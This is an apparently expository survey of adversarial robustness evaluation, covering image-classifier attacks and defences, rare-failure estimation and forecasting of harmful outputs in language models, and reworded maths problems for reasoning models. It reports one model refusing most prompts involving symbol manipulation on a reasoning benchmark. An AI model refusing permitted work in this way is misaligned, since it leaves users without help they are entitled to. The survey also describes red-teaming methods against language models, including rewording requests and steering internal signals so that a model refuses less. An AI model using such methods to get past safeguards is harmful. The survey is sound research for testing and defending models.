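Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its ordinary inputs, and a tester tries n of them, drawn independently. The chance that the system gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves failure rates of up to about

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 10,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure.

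The limit also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. For the addition program that fails only on long carries, the 0.03% limit would be correct for random sums, but an opponent could still make the program fail every time. To measure adversarial performance, a tester has to search for inputs that cause failures instead of sampling ordinary ones.

### Projected gradient descent

For images, the usual search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues used to approximate the inner maximum in adversarial training. The attacker needs white-box access and starts by adding a small random change to the image, within the cap ε. One backward pass through the network then gives the slope of the loss for every pixel value, which shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in the direction that raises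 the loss. If a value is now more than ε from the original, the attacker returns it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. The attacker then computes new slopes and repeats the process:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big),$$

where Π is the projection. (The word "descent" comes from methods that lower a quantity, whereas here the attacker raises the loss.)

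Suppose a colour value is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the cap is 8 and the step is 2, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start is 103 and the slope is positive for three steps, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection lowers to 108. If the slope then turns negative, the next value is 106.

On a linear classifier, the slopes are the same everywhere, so one large step would find the worst change. In a deep network, the slopes vary from image to image, so the attacker takes many small steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

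A weak network can look robust if the attack's steps are too small or its search stops too early. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, meant to remove these choices. It is now a standard test for image classifiers. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

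AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Different attacks often succeed on different images, so the combination is stronger than any one of them. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and 25 of those images are the same, together they fool it on 55. Measured robust accuracy then falls from 60% with either attack alone to 45% with both.

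### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a classifier can be fooled on a particular image, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image and see the mistake. When an attack fails, there may be no change that fools the classifier, or the search may have missed one. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between the attacker, who has to find only one way past a defence, and the defender, who has to show that no attack can succeed.

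Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the share of images that a system gets right with a certificate is a lower limit. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 35 of 100 images after an attack and has certificates for its correct answers on 40 others. Its robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%, because a better attack might succeed on some or all of the remaining 25 images.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, covered more than 120 models by 2022 and lists the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy beside its AutoAttack result. Listing both figures allows for uncertainty in the measurement.

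### Defences that hide the slopes

A defence can make projected gradient descent fail without removing the harmful changes. Suppose it rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the network. Values of 107, 108 and 109 all become 96, so a tiny change usually has no effect, and the slope that the attacker needs to follow is zero. But changing 108 to 113, which is within the usual cap of 8, moves the rounded value from 96 to 128. About half of all values are close enough to a rounding threshold for a permitted change to be enlarged in this way.

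Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients (a gradient is the full list of slopes). They examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no certificates. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and each of the three causes had a remedy.

- Some defences used steps like rounding, which have no useful slope. The attacker runs the image through the real defence but computes the slopes as if the rounding had changed nothing. The resulting direction is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.
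- Others changed the image or the network at random, so the slopes differed on every run. The attacker averages them over many runs.
- Others passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made the slopes extremely large or small. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables and avoids the chain.

These attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other, while staying within the limits set in the original papers. Some of those papers also added adversarial training, which these figures exclude. The two defences that did not obscure their gradients both used a form of adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' version was still 47% accurate on CIFAR-10.

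Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. One is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails. Such an attack can replace the whole image, so it should always succeed, and any failure is the fault of the search. Another is that an attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access. Other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the five signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because the signs do not cover every case.

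### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. By 2020, researchers who proposed defences commonly tried such attacks themselves, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had all tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is useful for comparing models but cannot establish that a new kind of defence works.

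"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 paper, proposed a defence that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The defence also had over 90% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and did not need adversarial training. If those figures had held up, they would have been strong evidence that a model can be made robust with little loss of accuracy.

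In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence using code released by its designers and attacked it on 100 test images from each collection. The table shows the defence's accuracy as they strengthened one of their attacks, and then under their two best attacks together.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
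| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, prepared on a copy with a simpler combining rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with slopes averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Two best attacks together | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10 is below the claimed 72% because the designers had not released their larger models. The further drop to 10.9% came entirely from known techniques. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing the combining rule with a plain average, finding harmful changes for that easier-to-attack copy, and using them on the real defence.

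The defence had looked convincing because it withstood AutoAttack and because large changes aimed at a class such as "cat" produced images with catlike features, as they often do for robust networks. Zhang and colleagues found that neither result was reliable evidence here. They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a harmful change nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find a harmful change in other cases could not show that none existed.

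Attacks can also contain errors. The first version of this re-evaluation measured the size limit at each stage from the previous stage's result, so the total change could grow to ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. In the corrected attack, one program saves the altered images and a separate one tests them against the original defence. Without such a check, the measured accuracy under attack may be too low, so it can't be treated as an upper limit on robust accuracy.

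*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, in which published defences that had seemed strong failed against adaptive attackers.

### Estimating rare failures without finding them

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for doing this on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than those in commercial use. The inputs were random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read, drawn from eight distributions such as English words or Python code. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each method roughly 65,000 runs to estimate probabilities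 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{event}]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{event}]\right].$$

Suppose a model fails only when all six tokens of an input are "x", and each token is independently "x" with probability 1/10. The failure rate is one in a million, so 10,000 ordinary samples would probably contain no failures. If the tester raises the probability of "x" to 1/2, one sample in 64 fails, or about 156 of the 10,000. The tester then multiplies each failure by (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 to correct for the change, and the average is again one in a million.

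Importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that avoids this search. It records the model's final internal signal on each run, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,000 runs then give over four billion artificial signals, and the estimated failure probability is the share of them that would produce the target token. If a failure needs two independent conditions that each occur once in 10,000 runs, the tester will see each condition several times but almost never both together. The artificial pairs still give the right probability of one in 100 million. But uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and with many more runs the method stopped improving before it matched importance sampling.

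On the four-layer model, the better version of importance sampling had the same average loss as a method that overestimates every probability by a factor of about 11. The equivalent factor was about 23 for the artificial pairs and 36 for the best constant guess. Wu and Hilton improved each method's estimates by adjusting them using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester would not normally have.

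In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) dropped that adjustment and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Their method starts with many internal signals, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly varied copies of them, and repeats these steps until the copies produce the token. If it keeps a tenth of the signals in each of seven rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁷.

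When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did better than the artificial pairs on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the artificial pairs did better because they tend to overestimate, a bias that may be acceptable in a safety test. Neither method gives a formal guarantee, and some of the internal signals they count may not correspond to any text that a user could enter. The true values are also uncertain at this scale, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

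### Forecasts from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst request will be when a model receives far more requests than anyone has tested. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on most runs and a harmful answer on a few. For each test request, they measure the probability of the harmful answer. They then fit a line to the ten highest values, on a scale where theory suggests the extremes follow a straight line, and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

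For example, the most dangerous request in 100 might have a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 requests and about 3.4 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then produce the harmful answer about once in 2,400 attempts, although a test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown no harmful answers.

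Jones and colleagues tested Claude models from 2024 on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many other words.

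The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study opponents who change their requests in response to the model's answers.

Estimating the probability that a model will give any harmful answer to a request normally requires sampling many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20 with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal signals to make it refuse less often, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single requests to small models that do not reason step by step before answering.

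Researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five language models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes could inflate the second figure for each model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 on average would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

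Small changes in wording had a large effect. Without trying to make the requests more effective, Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each one in 25 ways, far fewer than an opponent could try. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates could exaggerate such differences, but ordinary sampling of answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates gave similar results.

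## What image classifiers show

Researchers have spent years attacking and defending classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, so it is a good test of whether the gap between accuracy and robustness has closed. The table lists some of the models that set new records in RobustBench's ranking at the usual perturbation cap of 8/255. Robust accuracy here is the lowest accuracy measured under any known attack, which can be below the AutoAttack score.

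| Year | What changed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, at a marginally smaller cap | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images, by Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better ways of varying the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
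| 2023 | 50 million computer-generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years, and standard accuracy rose by 6.5. TRADES raised robust accuracy but lowered standard accuracy. Each later model in the table improved on both.

Some entries in the ranking show the effect of data or size alone. A 2020 paper reports results for the same network design trained with and without extra images. The extra images raised standard accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. A 2021 paper reports results for networks of three sizes trained with the same 100 million generated images. The smallest reached 87.35% standard and 58.50% robust accuracy, and the largest reached 88.74% and 66.10%. Both comparisons support the view that much of the gap between standard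 and robust accuracy comes from limited data and model size.

However, the gap has not closed. An opponent can still make the 2024 record-holder misclassify more than a quarter of the test images. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison has 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Obtaining certificates means giving up much more standard accuracy. One network in the ranking has certificates for 32.24% of the test images and keeps 32.64% accuracy under attack, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Its standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

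### A record that a stronger attack removed

The highest AutoAttack score in the ranking is 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* gives the same figure for its most robust CIFAR-10 model. That model adds a step called MeanSparse to the 2024 record-holder. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the network's internal signals, which can also hide the gradients that an attack follows. When attackers substituted a usable gradient for that step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without MeanSparse.

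Two other models with MeanSparse also lost their apparent improvement under an attack adapted to the defence. One fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it modifies. The other, on CIFAR-100, fell from 44.78% to 42.25% according to RobustBench, below the unmodified network's 42.66%.

The April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 ranking has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Progress may have continued outside the ranking, but many recent papers work with much smaller networks, whose scores are far below the record. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), for example, reports 50.45% robust accuracy for a ResNet18. The paper adds a safeguard that makes a low-compute form of adversarial training reliable. Without the safeguard, the method suddenly lost its robustness in about half of the training runs.

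In Wang and colleagues' comparison, two established methods gave a similar small network about 50% robust accuracy and 81% to 82% standard accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents another new defence that still lowers standard accuracy modestly, and describes this as a common trade-off.

### Choosing an ordinary model for comparison

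How much standard accuracy robust models appear to lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. The table gives the results for all 186 robust models in *VanillaBench*, including those for other datasets and limits. The last three columns show the average shortfall in standard accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit on the change | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Below best ordinary model | Below matched model | Below matched model, exact matches only |
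|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

A matched comparison is fairer than a comparison with the best ordinary model, which may be larger or have a better design. But for 94 of the 184 matched models, nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same design, so *VanillaBench* used a related design as a proxy. For instance, it compared robust WideResNet-70-16 networks with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, a smaller network with 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 might do better, which would make the true gap wider.

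The proxies seem to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model there has 75.13% standard accuracy, and *VanillaBench* puts it 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would therefore be 95.34%, which is exactly the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The similar WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If the comparison used the CIFAR-10 figure by mistake, the average gap of 17.47 points is too large. The average of 13.96 points avoids this problem but covers only ten models. Some figure captions are also wrong, including one that says no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, although the tables give an average of 87.49%.

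Some robust models had higher standard accuracy than their matches, but by at most 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the limit on total size and 0.39 points on ImageNet. In the other two comparisons, every robust model was below its match. The CIFAR-10 models with higher accuracy had only proxy matches. The ImageNet matches were exact, but *VanillaBench* took its standard ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe, although a better one was available. These small leads are not strong evidence that models can be robust without losing standard accuracy.

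The gap has narrowed unevenly. On ImageNet, the average robust model was 30 points below the best ordinary model in 2020, 18 points below in 2022 and 14 in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew from 6 points in 2018 to 15 in 2020, then shrank to 6 in 2023 and grew again to 8 in 2024. The 2018 gap was small because it compared a single robust model with a weaker ordinary one; the best ordinary accuracy rose from 93.57% to 99.37% the following year. The averages also mix small networks with large ones, so the best models are a better guide to what is possible. The ten most robust models were 13.06 points below the best ordinary model on ImageNet, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 5.85 on CIFAR-10.

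### Combining an ordinary and a robust classifier

The robust models that come closest to the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 combine two networks. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines an ordinary network with a robust one without retraining either. The method relies on robust networks' tendency to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary networks often make very confident mistakes when attacked.

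The combined score for class i is

$$f_i(x)=(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),$$

where gᵢ is 1 for the class that the ordinary network chooses and 0 for every other class, hᵢ is the probability that the robust network gives to class i, and α is between one half and 1.

Suppose α = 0.6, the ordinary network predicts "dog", and the robust network assigns 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog". "Cat" scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "dog" scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, so the final prediction is "cat", matching the robust network. If the robust network assigns only 50% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the scores are 0.30 and 0.58, and the final prediction is "dog", matching the ordinary network.

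The robust network's first choice determines the combination's output whenever it leads the second choice by more than (1 − α)/α, about 0.67 here. If the robust network is right and keeps a lead of that size under every allowed change, the combination is robust on that image however badly the ordinary network fails. On unaltered images, the ordinary network can correct the robust network's mistakes when the lead is smaller.

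MixedNUTS also adjusts the robust network's confidence, raising it when one class is clearly ahead and lowering it when several are close. The adjustment has only three parameters, which a search over 512 combinations can set in seconds once the attacked examples are ready. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 percentage points more standard accuracy than the best single robust network and only 0.87 points less robust accuracy.

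On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy, the latter measured with an attack adapted to the combination. *VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest shortfall from the best ordinary model, 4.27 points, but that figure matches a related combination called adaptive smoothing, which has 95.23% standard and 68.06% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS is 4.31 points short. Both combinations are less robust than the record-holder, but they recover some of its lost accuracy by choosing which network to rely on, so at least that part of the loss was avoidable, though this requires running two networks.

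### How robust accuracy grows with computation

The 2024 record came from an attempt to work out how much scale alone could achieve. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. For images of perfect quality, they modelled the loss as

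$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The fit was useful at ordinary scales. It suggested that an earlier record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The new record of 73.71% took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

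Better images also help, because they lower E, the part of the loss that more scale would not remove. In one version of the model, E is 0.56 for one of the best image generators and 0.48 for perfect images. With perfect images and 10²⁵ operations, the predicted loss is 0.53, most of which is E. Bartoldson and colleagues expected robust accuracy to level off near 90% and estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips of the time.

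That forecast extends the curve to hundreds of millions of times the computation used in the largest experiment. It also assumes the same family of networks and much the same training method. A better method could have a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better designs and algorithms. They also conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark, but a limit fitted to one family of networks cannot establish this. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that some function could keep every original CIFAR-10 label when images are changed within this cap. The gap has persisted through years of work and large increases in scale, which is good evidence that robustness is difficult but does not prove that every accurate classifier must be fragile.

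### People looking at the same attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether the remaining errors were due to the network or to the attacked images themselves. Three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record-holder got wrong. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average, and did much better on the unaltered versions. If they were also right on the 7,371 attacked images that the network labelled correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

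This figure is close to the predicted plateau, but it does not measure human robustness, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the three people. A footnote in the paper makes the same point. The three people also did not look at the 7,371 images they were counted as getting right. The network may have kept the original label on some of these images even though it no longer fit, as in Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits.

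The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing another animal where the original showed a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The invalid images therefore explain some of the measured gap, but most of the network's errors remain.

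### Whether adversarial images sway people

Robustness is harder to test in people than in networks, although people are often cited as proof that a system can be both accurate and robust. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, explain that if the brain conclusively resisted some class of adversarial examples, a machine could in principle do so too. The usual attacks require gradients, which an attacker cannot calculate for a brain. Experimenters instead have to design image changes on networks and see whether they also affect people, which is a much weaker test than a white-box attack.

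The test also needs a definition of error that doesn't depend on what people see in the altered image. If the correct label were whatever people reported, no image could fool them. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used the label people gave to the original image, and assumed the alterations were too small to change the true class. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) adds that an image that is simply hard to recognise should not count as adversarial.

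Elsayed and colleagues designed image changes that fooled ten networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs images as the eye does. They showed the altered images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds. Each colour value changed by 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. As a control, they turned the same change upside down for some images, which preserves its size but breaks its alignment with the picture. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the adversarial changes lowered people's accuracy by about 10%.

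*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a small effect on people even without a time limit. People confused cats and dogs on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls, though part of this difference may be because the changes hid useful details. Further experiments, with changes of only 2/255 to 16/255, showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People's choices matched the networks' outputs only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, which is a much weaker effect than mistaking one object for another.

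Image changes designed on robust networks affect people much more than changes designed on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With a total change of size 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same size designed on an ordinary network had hardly any effect. Changes designed to steer people towards a chosen animal succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

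A change of size 30 is about 20/255 per colour value if it is spread evenly over the image, which is five times the usual ImageNet cap. People were less easily disrupted than the robust network, but not immune. The same amount of disruption took a change about twice as large. Many of these images may show a convincing new animal, in which case people were right to change their answer.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks, which can find changes that alter what people see, have also learned human categories. The study used 1,008 generated images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the study's four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants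 matched them at least 85% of the time.

The classifiers' average agreement with people had to be near 50%, because a person who agreed with one classifier in a pair disagreed with the other. But people did not agree more often with the more robust classifiers, even though robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring networks closer to human vision without reproducing its categories. Human vision still suggests that better combinations of accuracy and robustness are possible, but nobody has measured how well people would resist an opponent who could search for the images they are most likely to get wrong.

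### Changes outside the threat model

Even a network that performed as well as people under the usual cap on the size of changes might fail against other changes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that networks trained for one size of change perform substantially worse when the attacker uses another. The paper proposes a single network that takes the expected size as an extra input, and reports that it is more robust when that expected size is wrong.

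Robustness transfers even less reliably between different kinds of change. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic distortions, which warp an image, gave little protection against some other changes and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, 2022) relates the loss of robustness to how far each set of changes can shift a network's internal features. Robustness may not carry over if unforeseen changes can shift the features much further than the changes used in training can. Training the network to keep its features more stable improved its resistance to unforeseen attacks.

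Networks do much better on images with damage that wasn't designed to fool them. In RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions such as noise and blur, the two leading entries have 92.78% accuracy on damaged images and over 96.5% on clean ones. Their clean accuracy is higher than that of any adversarially robust model in the CIFAR-10 ranking. Their designers used different methods, such as combining several heavily pruned networks or mixing noise into the training images. The corruption test also does not search for the worst change to each image.

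## What language models that reason step by step show

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They can use more computation at answer time on a hard question, and users can often choose roughly how much reasoning a model does. If a model fails under attack because it reasons too little before answering, longer reasoning might make it more robust without the loss of standard accuracy that adversarial training usually causes in image classifiers.

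The opponent in these tests rewords a problem or adds text to it without changing the correct answer. Unlike pixel changes, rewordings have no natural measure of size, so a person or another program has to check that each altered problem still has the same answer.

### Average and worst-case accuracy over ten rewordings

Suppose someone rewrites every problem in a test in ten ways, and a model solves 95% of the problems in each of the ten versions. Its average accuracy is 95%. An opponent who can pick the worst version of each problem needs only one failure in ten. If the errors are independent, the model solves all ten versions of a problem with probability

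$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60,$$

so about 60% of the problems survive. If the same 5% of problems fail in every version, 95% survive. If each version breaks a different 5%, only half do. The same average is therefore compatible with a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 50% to 95%, and an experimenter has to record which problems fail in which versions to find out where in that range a model lies.

Some failures on reworded problems may come from randomness in a language model's answers rather than from the wording. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on every attempt and is asked each question ten times in exactly the same words, it will answer correctly all ten times on about 60% of the questions. A fair test of rewording needs repeated runs of the original problem as a control.

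### Results on reworded problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early test, turned the grade-school word problems in GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers, and also inserted clauses that had no bearing on the answer. For example, a problem about how many pencils a shop sold might mention that eight of them were green. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). *GSM-Symbolic* concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning, though the test measured only their answers and could not locate the cause inside them. CatAttack, a 2025 method by Rajeev and colleagues, looked for misleading sentences that work on any problem, so an opponent can find one and reuse it.

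Accuracy fell much less in several tests from 2026. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, both in their original form and with changes such as different names or numbers. When the model reasoned in ordinary language, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems. It solved about 1.8% of the problems only in their original form, so it presumably solved about 0.5% only in their altered form. Letting the model write and run Python code did not make it more robust. New numbers usually change the correct answer, so this test measures consistency across similar problems more than resistance to adversarial examples.

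In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing one set of maths problems without changing their answers lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.7% and that of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, from 94.0% to 89.1%. On another set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

*Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a model with 375 billion parameters from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a model with 7 billion from 80% to 70%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these drops are one problem and three problems. When the experimenters combined the models with Lean, a proof checker, both models solved all 30 problems in both versions. But 30 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and each problem had only one paraphrase.

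Stranger alterations cause larger drops in accuracy, and an average over them can hide a much larger drop from one alteration. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transformed the text of earlier AIME problems in 13 ways, including one that arranges it in a snaking vertical path. The table gives the average drop in accuracy over all 13.

| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
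| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Gemini's average drop was small, but on the vertical layout its accuracy was only 65%, and Qwen3's was close to 1%. An opponent would use that layout every time. Claude's figure instead reflects its refusal of most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal is unhelpful but does not give the user a wrong answer, so refusals and wrong answers should be counted separately. These layouts are also hard to read, and failure to recover the text is not evidence that a model would get the mathematics wrong.

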